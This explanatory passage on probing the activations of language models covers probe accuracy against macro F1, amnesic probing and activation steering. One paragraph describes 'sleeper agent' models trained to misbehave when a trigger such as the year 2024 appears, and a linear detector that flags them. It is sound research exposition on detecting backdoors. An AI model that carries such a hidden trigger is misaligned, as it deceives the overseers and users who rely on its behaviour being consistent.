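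Huq and colleagues also tested their probes on a dataset with no label for contradictory documents, so the probes only had to tell whether the documents were sufficient. Accuracy was between 84% and 92%, which they describe as strong, but macro F1, which gives both classes equal weight, was only 0.63 to 0.65. On a two-way version of the original task, with results for three of the four language models, macro F1 was between 0.78 and 0.88. Accuracy on the new dataset was probably high because one class was very common, and the probes did much worse on the rarer one.

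Success on new data does not show what a probe has found, either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment with "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared, such as the year 2024. The detector used a single direction, calculated by taking the average activations for prompts in which the model says it is doing something dangerous and subtracting the average for prompts in which it says it isn't. None of these prompts contained the trigger or the bad behaviour, yet the detector's AUC was above 0.99. The researchers who built it argued that the trigger changes the activations so much that many different directions would separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. The detector could therefore work well even if its direction didn't represent danger or deception. Trying random directions, or pairs of prompts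 about a harmless subject, would be a good control.

None of these tests shows that the model uses the property. In experiments Belinkov describes, researchers trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, so knowing it could not help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the models' activations.

To test for use, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the model's output changes. In amnesic probing, she removes the direction found by a linear probe. If h is the list of activations and w is the list of the probe's weights, she replaces h with

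h − (h·w / w·w) w.

For example, if h = (3, 4) and w = (2, 0), then h·w is 6 and w·w is 4, so she subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0) from h and gets (0, 4). The probe can no longer learn anything from the first number. If the model then does worse at its own task, it may have been using the property, although the change could also have damaged other information. If the model does just as well, it may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

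Mehrafarin and Konstas also tried to change the output by turning Llama's activations in a particular direction. They calculated a direction for each question from the activations that had led to the right answer and those that had not. This raised accuracy on immediate answers from 46% to 85%. But calculating the directions required knowing which insertions had produced the correct answer, so the result does not show that the model could have found the directions itself. When the researchers averaged the directions over all questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. A linear probe could separate successful activations from unsuccessful ones across questions, but that shared difference did not provide a single direction that would help the model answer them.
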